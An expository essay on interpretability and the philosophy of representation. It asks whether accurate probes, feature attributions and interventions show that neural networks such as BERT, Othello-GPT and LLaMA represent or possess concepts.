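# Do accurate probes and feature attributions show that a neural network represents a concept?

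## What is claimed when a network is said to represent a concept?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, many millions of times. Engineers choose this procedure, but they don't choose what the network learns from it, and the parts of the finished network are not labelled. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a network has learned and how it gets from input to output.

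Researchers in this area often conclude that a network "represents X", where X may be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. In many cases, their evidence is that a small classifier can predict X from the network's internal numbers. It is hard to tell whether this evidence supports the conclusion, partly because "represents X" can mean at least four different things.

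### Activations, layers and directions

The units of a network are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the numbers from the layer before it. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the network as a chain of these lists, in which the input is a⁰, layer 1 computes a¹ from a⁰, layer 2 computes a² from a¹, and the last list is the output. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, there is one list for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it.

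Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, a list of d numbers fixes a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction φ in this space is a list of fixed weights, one for each unit. The projection φ·h measures how far an activation h lies along φ, and is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

Directions matter because single units turned out to be poor candidates for carrying one meaning each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how early work tried to interpret units one by one, and how later studies found many units that respond strongly to several things with no apparent connection. The usual response is the linear representation hypothesis, on which a concept corresponds to a direction and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

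h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each α measures how strongly the matching concept is present in the input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) starts from the same sum. Many researchers also claim that a network has far more of these directions than the space has dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular and must overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat the linear picture as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and the overlap as a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models.

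### Probes, attributions, features and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes the set-up by splitting the network in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input s into an activation h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into the output. The probe also receives h(s), and is trained on one set of labelled inputs and tested on another. A property is decodable when a probe can predict it from the activations better than suitable baselines can. This does not require the network's output, so a probe could score just as well without the downstream part.

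Input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image classifier, a common method computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which estimates how much the prediction would change if that pixel changed slightly. The scores form a map of the influential regions. Barez and colleagues point out that such a map does not show how the network encodes those regions in its activations or what later layers do with them.

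In the broadest usage, a feature is any unit, direction or learned component of activations that researchers label with a property. Many features in recent work come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers name the directions afterwards ("Golden Gate Bridge", "positive sentiment") by inspecting the inputs on which each one is active.

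An intervention is a change that researchers make to a network's activations while it runs, to see what effect the change has. Ablation removes information from the activations, and steering adds information to them. To steer whether a language model refuses, for example, researchers take the average activation on prompts that the model refuses, subtract the average on similar prompts that it answers, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations on a new prompt. Barez and colleagues review experiments in which interventions of this kind strongly altered how often models refused.

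### From "decodable" to "has the concept"

Harding's main example shows how much the possible claims differ. BERT is a language model trained on raw text to fill in hidden words and tell whether one sentence follows another. Suppose engineers then train it further to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, with a small classifier on top that reads an activation from the last layer. The model wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher explains the error by saying that the model mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. Harding made up the error, and needs the explanation only to be the sort of claim that could be true or false.

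If BERT represents part of speech, then part of speech should at least be decodable from its activations, so that a probe trained on other sentences can separate nouns from verbs. But decodability is a statistical fact, and it could hold even if no later layer responded to the difference. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction using refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict that a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't yet show that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer may encode some other property that affects both the activations and the refusals.

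A stronger claim is that the network uses the information it carries. For BERT, this would mean that the downstream layers use the difference between nouns and verbs to sort sentences, so removing only that information would make the sorting worse. If so, this helps to explain why BERT gets most sentences right, but it got the sentence about the waltzes wrong.

To explain the failure, the researcher needs the claim that the activation represents part of speech. "It took 'waltzes' for a verb" means that on this sentence some internal state stood for *verb* although the word was a noun, and that the rest of the network then ran as usual on that incorrect information. A correlation alone can't account for such a mistake. If the number of umbrellas in the street tracks rain, a dry day with many umbrellas is an exception to the correlation, but the umbrellas haven't misrepresented the weather.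 For there to be a mistake, the state must have the function of indicating part of speech, which is why Harding lists the possibility of misrepresentation beside information and use among the criteria for representation. The claim also leads to a different prediction than a rival explanation does. If the claim is right, switching the state from *verb* to *noun*, with everything else held fixed, should make BERT accept the sentence. If the failure instead occurs because the classifier on top makes errors on rare words like "waltzes", the switch should have no effect.

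Harding gives a second example. When GPT-3 is given the sentence "the doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asked who was unwell, it answers "the patient". If "she" is changed to "he", it answers "the doctor". One hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. Engineers who try to "de-bias" a model by editing its internal states rely on a claim of this kind, and if the claim is false, they may be editing the wrong thing.

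None of this shows that networks contain such states. Harding finds it plausible that they do, but allows that all talk of networks representing linguistic properties might be misleading. In that case, we could accurately describe how a network turns lists of numbers into other lists, and which inputs lead to which outputs, but there would be no accurate intermediate description in terms of nouns and verbs.

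The strongest of the four claims is that the network has the concept. A state at one layer might represent part of speech to sort sentences while the network still lacks the concept *verb*, because having a concept involves doing many things with it. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, deliberately sets a standard modest enough for some animals to meet. On his account, concepts are fairly stable and revisable representations that combine with one another and explain how their owner succeeds at certain tasks. He borrows the example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. It is natural to credit this dog with separate concepts of the other two dogs, and of *partner* and *threat*, because it combines them in different ways.

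Boge doubts that the networks he studied meet even this standard. He proposes that they develop "functional concept proxies", substructures that do everything a concept would do on some set of tasks but fail to do so on tasks outside it. Even an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for *person*, Boge says, although the door's designers put it there, whereas a deep network can develop proxies by itself. He doubts that networks have full concepts partly because the systems of his day were trained narrowly, and he expected it to be more defensible to attribute concepts to systems with several kinds of input. Such systems are now common, so that part of his case needs new evidence. His more durable point is that people can often interpret a network in terms of a concept that the network does not have.

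Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, adds that learning a concept comes in degrees. For example, a child may add positive numbers correctly but make mistakes with negative ones. The meaning of "concept" also varies. Barez and colleagues use it for any distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. A network could contain many concepts in that sense but none in Boge's. For this reason, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) separates the question of whether language models possess concepts with the key properties of human ones from the question of how those concepts are represented.

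Published work easily conflates these claims. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recount how researchers trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. The stated aim of one resulting paper was to extract the model's "internal belief", and its title claimed that the internal state "knows" when the model is lying. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that a state that carries information is not a belief unless the system uses it in ways that fit what is supposedly believed. Later experimenters responded by intervening on the activations as well as decoding them.

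### Two meanings of "representation"

Part of the difficulty is that "representation" has two senses. Machine learning researchers often use the word for any activation. In that sense a network represents its input at every layer by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for internal states that explain behaviour. If a system represents a property in this sense, it would have failed at its task had it not represented that property. This sense applies to components of a system and does not imply that the system as a whole thinks or is aware of anything. Harding argues that researchers who call every activation a representation often go on to give explanations, like the one about the waltzes, that need the philosophers' sense. Williams and colleagues suspect that the looser usage caught on because people already assumed that activations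 explain behaviour in this way.

Philosophers also separate the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In the BERT example, the vehicle would be some property of the activations and the content would be *verb*. Only the vehicle has causal effects inside the network, and we use the content to make sense of those effects. Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations over all the inputs of a task, because a single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it.

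Researchers use the word "feature" for both the content of a representation and its vehicle. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses it for content, defining a feature as a property of the input that people can interpret and that the activations encode. Given the word "dog", for example, a model may extract "animal" and "has four legs". Barez and colleagues use it for a vehicle, a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the representation space a feature, and leave it to further evidence whether the subspace means anything. A direction that predicts sentiment but fails every causal test is therefore a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition, though perhaps a meaningless one, but not under Barez and colleagues'. How much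 someone claims by reporting that they "found the sentiment feature" depends on which definition they use.

It can also be unclear who is doing the representing. In Newton's law of gravitation, m represents mass because physicists use it that way. Boge distinguishes this from an animal's own representations, which guide its behaviour however anyone else interprets them. A trained network might be a representation for scientists, as when biologists use one to predict the shapes of proteins, without having representations of its own. Even then, Boge argues, researchers do not use the individual weights to stand for anything in the protein; at most, the network as a whole stands for some aspect of it.

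Freiesleben offers a definition that falls between the two cases and fits neither well. He proposes that a part of a model represents a learned concept if the part becomes active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He intends this as scientific representation and gives Newton's m as an illustration. But physicists decided what m stands for, and nobody decided what a unit deep in a trained network stands for, so whether the unit represents a concept depends entirely on his two conditions. These are roughly decodability plus use. They include no condition about error and would not by themselves support the diagnosis of the waltzes sentence. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) nevertheless uses the definition, because the relation between the features that researchers extract and the concepts that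 people have is still an open question.

Even if a feature met every condition for representing a concept, researchers could be realists or instrumentalists about it. A realist would believe that the feature exists in the network much as described, just as scientific realists believe that atoms do in the world. An instrumentalist would use the feature to predict and steer the network without believing that it exists.

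## What must an internal state do to count as a representation?

Harding proposes three criteria, drawn from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. A pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Most of her work goes into turning these criteria into experiments to run on a network.

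### Measuring information

Harding divides the network into an upstream encoder, which produces the activation h(s) for an input s, and a downstream decoder. A task D is a finite set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. A property is a finite set of labels Z, such as *noun* and *verb*, and each input has a true probability distribution over these labels. For "waltzes" in the sentence about John, the true distribution gives *noun* a probability of 1.

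The activations carry information about Z to the extent that knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty after seeing it. The second term is hard to compute directly, but a probe gives an upper bound, because its expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h). Suppose half the words are nouns and half are verbs, so H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits. Then the activations carry at least roughly 0.8 bits of information about part of speech. A successful probe is therefore enough to meet the first criterion.

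### Testing for use and for error

To test whether a network uses information about Z, Harding asks what would happen if an activation lost some of that information but kept everything else. This is difficult because nobody knows how the decoder reads the information. Researchers can write down every multiplication in the later layers without learning whether any of them amounts to checking for a verb. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the decoder, considering every successful probe for Z that plausibly models how the decoder could read the property. She provisionally suggests limiting these to linear probes that are no larger than their accuracy requires.

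In practice, her "ablate" intervention would work as follows, on an input that the network handles well:

1. Train several plausible probes for Z, and several for each other property Y that might affect the output.
2. Find a change to h(s) that makes every probe for Z less certain, which means that the entropy of its predictions rises.
3. Check that the probes for each Y give nearly the same predictions as before.
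4. Run the decoder on the changed activation, and see whether the output gets worse in the way one would expect from a loss of information about Z.

Suppose BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it does this by using information about which nouns are singular, removing that information should make the two verbs roughly equally probable. Step 3 is needed because removing it might also damage the information about which noun is the subject, which would have the same effect on the probabilities. Step 4 excludes irrelevant damage. For example, a switch from "is" to "was" might make a model's output worse, but it would not show that the model had been using information about singular and plural.

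The "correct" intervention tests for misrepresentation, on an input that the network gets wrong. Only step 2 changes. Researchers look for a change that moves the predictions of every probe for Z closer to the true label distribution. If the output then improves in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented Z. In the waltzes example, the change would switch the part of speech from *verb* to *noun*, and researchers would use the probes to confirm that it had worked. They would need to test each layer separately, because the error might appear at one layer but not another. The test also requires an actual error, whereas the criterion requires only that error be possible, so a network that never mistook a noun for a verb could still represent part of speech.

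No experiment can include every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding accepts this and treats the two interventions as ideals, with experiments that come closer to them giving stronger support to a claim about representation. She offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, because different theories will specify them differently.

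Boge's example of an automatic door shows why the three criteria may be incomplete. The signal from the electric eye to the motor carries information about whether a person is there, and the door uses that information to open at the right times. If a rolling shopping trolley triggers the signal, correcting the signal would keep the door shut. The signal therefore seems to meet all three criteria, but few people would say that a door represents anything.

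### Where the standard of correctness comes from

The door's designers decided what counts as a mistake. In Harding's account, the researcher likewise chooses the task, so whether a state counts as a representation depends on that choice. Other philosophers want the standard for mistakes to come from the system itself.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, what an internal state represents depends on the system's history. As Harding presents the theory, a state represents a property if it carries correlational information about the property and if this helps explain how the system performs a "task function". A task function is a fairly robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason, not by coincidence. A representation is incorrect when it leads the system to treat the input as having a property that the input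 lacks.

For a network, the evidence would be a probe that succeeds on new inputs, an ablation that harms performance, and a training history that stabilised the behaviour. The training history is easy to supply for the version of BERT that engineers trained to judge grammar. It is harder to supply for GPT-3, which learned to predict text and was never trained to work out who "she" is in the sentence about the doctor and the patient. Harding considers it unclear whether learning from a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, could stabilise a task function. A follower of Shea would have to argue that text prediction had already made GPT-3 good at interpreting pronouns.

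Teleosemantics, the wider family of theories, holds that what a state represents depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Fred Dretske developed versions of this idea. Neander's example is the toad, which has perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution kept these states because they helped toads catch flies, so in her view the states represent small, dark, moving objects.

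These theories differ on when a state is in error. If the encoder works as it should but the input is unlike anything in training, the activation can still misrepresent the input on Shea's account. Harding notes that followers of Neander's approach will usually deny this, because nothing inside the system has malfunctioned. Whether BERT misrepresented "waltzes" could therefore depend on both why the activation was wrong and what the correct intervention does to the output.

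Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training gives language models selected functions. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that increase fitness. They consider it irrelevant that mutations are random while training adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the error, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

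This is a good reply, but it only shows that a network can have states with selected functions. To show that a particular state has one, researchers would need evidence that training kept the state because it tracked the property. They could check copies of the network saved during training to see whether the state began to track nouns and verbs when doing so started to reduce the error. Ablating the state in the finished network is weaker evidence, because it shows what the state contributes now but not why training kept it. The closest case in Goldstein and Levinstein's survey is a small network that learned addition with numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face. Neel Nanda and colleagues followed it through training and found that it first memorised answers, then developed a general method, and finally discarded what it had memorised.

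### Structural correspondence

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie argue instead that a set of states represents a domain by sharing its structure. On a map, for example, the distances between symbols mirror the distances between places. On this view, the relations among a network's activations should mirror the relations among the things they represent.

Some of the evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein collect fits this description well. Models trained only on text arrange colour words in activation space in a way that partly matches how similar the colours look to people. More striking evidence comes from Adam Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences of symbols generated by a process with hidden states. An ideal predictor would hold a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. The mathematics of the process determines how the resulting sets of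 probabilities are arranged, sometimes as a fractal. Shai and colleagues found the predicted arrangement in the residual stream. Such a specific pattern is unlikely to appear there by accident, although the data were artificial.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found less direct evidence. They gave GPT-3 sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. Yetman (2025) reports in *Representation in large language models* that the right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when names and codes were paired at random. When Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between colours, the score was 36 per cent, so GPT-3 was probably not recalling memorised pairs. But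 the experiment measured answers rather than activations, so it did not identify any internal states with the structure of the colour space.

Even the direct evidence faces two further problems. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that many different domains can share one structure, so structure alone does not determine what a state is about. A correspondence may also go unused. In Yetman's example, someone who uses a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk is not using the information it carries about the city's streets. Researchers would need to show that a network's behaviour depends on the relations themselves. For example, moving an activation from the place for red to the place for orange should make the model answer as if the colour were orange.

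### More than a causal relay

The philosopher William Ramsey raised a more general objection in 2017, which Yetman takes up. He warned that loose use of "representation" was reducing the claim that minds work by using representations to the claim that something inside them is causally relevant. Ramsey requires a posited representation to do something that a mere relay does not. The door's signal fails this test. An interrupted beam closes a switch and the switch starts a motor, which completely explains why the door opens. Adding that the signal represents a person explains nothing more.

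According to Yetman, representations add an explanation of robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions. In an example he borrows from Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An account in terms of muscles and nerve cells would be different for each set of conditions. If the squirrel has internal states that stand for the feeder and the layout of the garden, one explanation covers them all. The comparable evidence from a network would be a single state that affects many different outputs across very different inputs. Altering the state should then change each output as expected from the state's supposed content.

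Yetman turns this into four conditions. The state must carry information about a feature, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. He claims these conditions are jointly sufficient for representation but leaves open whether they are necessary.

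Yetman deliberately requires robust behaviour, whereas Shea requires successful behaviour. A map is still a map even if a traveller always holds it upside down and reliably gets lost. The example is persuasive, but without a success requirement, Yetman's conditions, like Freiesleben's definition, do not specify what would make a state incorrect. The diagnosis about "waltzes" would therefore need an added standard of correctness like Shea's or Harding's.

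The door may also meet Yetman's conditions, since it opens for people of different heights and walking speeds. He allows that robustness is relative to a task and an environment, with no universal threshold. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some conditions on representation to some degree, and claim only that language models meet them to a higher degree. If so, saying that a system has representations is not very informative without also saying how widely it uses them.

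### Do language models meet the conditions?

Yetman argues that they do. He begins with the rival hypothesis that a language model is a giant look-up table. A look-up table stores inputs and their outputs, so it can retrieve answers but not work out new ones. For instance, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Yetman thinks the claim by Emily Bender and colleagues that language models are "stochastic parrots" can be read as this hypothesis, although he allows that the phrase may describe only the models' task and not their method.

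His main evidence against it is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. At its best, the model produced legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When Li's team retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. A model that could only retrieve stored sequences would have failed on the missing quarter.

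This is convincing evidence against pure memorisation, but it does not show that the model uses representations. Yetman treats look-up systems as finite state automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, and argues that language models are either automata of this kind without representations or more powerful machines with them. There are other options. A two-state automaton can tell whether a string of any length contains an even number of 1s without storing any strings. Every physical computer also has a finite memory, so being a finite automaton can't by itself prevent a system from having representations.

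Rules of thumb are another possibility, which Yetman himself discusses. He imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from a school she has never driven to from her current location. She might have a map in her head, but she might also be trying every road, or following a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to work in that city. We can't tell which from her arrival. Yetman concludes that no behaviour is diagnostic of representation, so the Othello scores can't complete his argument.

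Yetman therefore turns to Othello-GPT's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Whether this meets Harding's first criterion depends on which probes one admits. Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes, but Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with linear ones after changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". In both studies, editing the activations to alter a square changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board. This is the best evidence in Yetman's paper, because it uses a causal test to connect decodable information to robust behaviour. It supports his claim that some language models use representations some of the time, though Othello-GPT is a language model only in the sense that it predicts the next item in a sequence.

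Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from the leading theories of representation and claim that language models satisfy all of them. Three of the conditions concern information, structure and selection. The other two come from Jerry Fodor, who held that representations must cause behaviour and do so in patterns that resemble ordinary reasoning.

Goldstein and Levinstein rely on Othello-GPT and similar experiments for evidence of causation. The evidence for ordinary reasoning is weaker. In one study they cite, Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as, for example, a mop. They varied why somebody had made the object, what it looked like and how a person was using it. GPT-4's answers depended on these factors much as people's do, with the object's form and use mattering more than its original purpose. Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that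 GPT-4 had an internal causal model because they had examined only its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein are less reluctant because other researchers have found such models inside other networks.

The same problem affects their case as a whole, because their evidence for the five conditions comes from many different models, including a board-game model, GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 2 and a network that does clock arithmetic. This evidence may show that a transformer can meet each condition, but it does not show that any one state in any one language model meets all five, or even that the state with the right structure is the one that causes the behaviour. Someone who accepts only one of the theories may not need all five conditions, but most versions of these theories combine several.

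Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary evidence. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models that do well on standard tests can have internal models of their domain that are only partly coherent. Other researchers found that Othello-GPT may get from the board to the next move through thousands of separate rules rather than a few general principles. Those rules start from the state of the board, so the finding doesn't undermine the claim that the network represents the board. But it makes the network's use of the board look less like a person's reasoning about a game.

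A language model trained only to predict the next word could still represent the world. Some sceptics object that such training gives it no reason to do so, but Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world could be a good means of predicting words. An internal model of physics, for instance, would help it predict the text of a physics book. Finding out whether training actually produced such a model still requires looking inside the network.

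### Standards for belief-like states

Claims about what a model "believes" require more than representation. Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate, meaning mostly right about things the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, meaning that the network encodes truth in the same way across different subjects. Finally, the network should use the state in producing its output. According to Williams and colleagues, Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a state can meet these standards to different degrees, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

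An earlier experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann shows how a state can appear to meet the first standard but fail the second. They trained probes on the activations of a LLaMA model to separate true statements from false ones, with accuracy that Yetman puts between 72 and 97 per cent. Accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance, and the probes did badly even when their training data had included other negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences. This also casts doubt on Harding's suggestion that a probe's success on unseen inputs shows the correlation is more than a coincidence, since much depends on how different those inputs are from the training data.

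Yetman replies that the activations still carried information about truth, even if only indirectly. He compares them to cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to patterns of light on the retina, although the brain processes their signals as information about objects. The comparison supports the claim that the activations meet the information criterion, but not that they meet the others. We credit the visual system with representing objects because later areas use these signals to recognise things and guide action. To credit LLaMA with a representation of truth, researchers would need comparable evidence that its later layers use the signal as a sign of truth, including in sentences containing "not".

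## What does an accurate probe show?

The truth probes on LLaMA were often accurate, but their accuracy did not establish what they had detected. Probe accuracy is hard to interpret in general because it depends on more than the network being studied.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the parts of a probing experiment. The network under study, f, is trained on a dataset D_O to map an input x to an output ŷ. Its activation at layer l is f_l(x), which Harding writes as h(s). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted label ẑ, and learns from a second dataset, D_P, that pairs inputs with their correct labels z. For example, f might sort film reviews by sentiment while g predicts the part of speech of each word. Researchers freeze the weights of f, train g on some of the activations, and score it on the rest.

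Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) because it depends on the network f, the probe g, and their respective datasets, D_O and D_P. A score of 87.8 per cent could be high because f's activations are arranged in a way that helps the probe, because g is powerful, or because the labels in D_P are easy to guess. The score is calculated without using the network's output ŷ.

### A perfect probe for an unused unit

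A very small network shows why this matters. Suppose it sorts reviews into positive and negative using two inputs. The first, x₁, is the number of favourable words minus the number of unfavourable ones. The second, x₂, is 1 if the review is in the past tense and 0 if it is not. Two hidden units copy these inputs, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the network calls a review positive when y is above zero:

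y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂

A probe for tense can classify every review correctly by checking whether h₂ is above one half. But deleting the unit by setting h₂ to 0 changes no output, because the network multiplies h₂ by zero. In Harding's terms, the hidden layer carries information about tense but the network does not use it. Training need not remove such a copy, because the usual procedure adjusts a unit's incoming weights according to their effect on the error, and these weights have no effect on it.

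Something similar happens in networks trained on real text. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help the networks tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of networks for tense on separate sentences.

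With one design, the probe scored 82.9 per cent on the ordinary networks and 82.8 per cent on the networks for which tense had been useless. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe could not have reached these scores by memorising particular verbs, because the verbs in its test sentences did not appear in its training sentences. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular gave similar results.

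Much of this information was there before the networks learned the task. They started from word vectors, lists of numbers that an earlier program had learned for each word from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors instead, the tense score for the same design, trained on the full dataset, fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. They also found that networks trained on artificial data could encode a property well above chance even when it was random noise relative to the task.

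None of these networks was a transformer, so the figures may not apply to current models. The difficulty still applies, because a probe's accuracy does not show whether the task required the information or the information was incidentally encoded with the words.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe can also score well by learning much of the task itself. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe could label them accurately by recognising each word and memorising its label. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag, so that "table" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its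 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. They also tried a second task, in which the probe had to find the word on which a given word grammatically depends. In the control version, each word followed one of three random rules, such as always pointing to the first word of the sentence. Their results included the following percentages:

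| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

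The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger one can also learn nearly any arbitrary labelling of words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

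Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best solution to a control task is a look-up table, because each word always has the same tag, whereas in real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves a great deal of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Belinkov finds it unclear how to design control tasks for properties of whole sentences.

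Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes one that assigns a random tag to each distinct word in MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset.

### Information and ease of extraction

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reply that, if probing is meant to measure information, there is no difference. A layer computes its activation from the input alone, so the activation cannot contain more information about a property than the input does:

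I(z; f_l(x)) ≤ I(z; x)

Now suppose that no two sentences produce exactly the same activation. Then we can in principle recover the sentence from its activation, so no information has been lost either, and the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild. An activation is a list of real numbers, and there are so many more such lists than sentences that two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce the same one, at least if we ignore computer rounding.

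On this argument, BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about part of speech as the printed sentence does. A list of random numbers would carry the same information if every sentence had its own list, because the list would identify the sentence. However, training a probe on some of the lists would not help it decode the others. A perfect probe would get the same score on the activations as on the lists, and that score would measure how predictable parts of speech are in English rather than anything about the network. An actual probe's score depends on how easily it can extract the information.

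This is a problem for Harding's first criterion. If carrying information about a property only requires having some mutual information with it, then nearly every layer meets the criterion for nearly every property that one could work out from a sentence. The criterion excludes almost nothing unless it also limits how the information may be read.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that a probe can miss information that a network's activations contain. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either model, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's activation. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages they tested. In Turkish, BERT appeared to carry less information than fastText, which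 their argument rules out, so the probe must have missed some of the information in BERT's activations. On grammatical dependence, which relies more on context, BERT did better in every language, but by about 12 per cent at most.

They called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction without offering one. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov had proposed a measure that comes close in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It involves a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover the labels. For a thousand words with two equally common labels, the sender needs a thousand bits without help from the activations. In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in batches. After each batch, both parties train the same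 probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next batch. A property that the probe learns from a few examples takes fewer bits to send than one it has to memorise word by word, even if the probe's final accuracy is the same in both cases.

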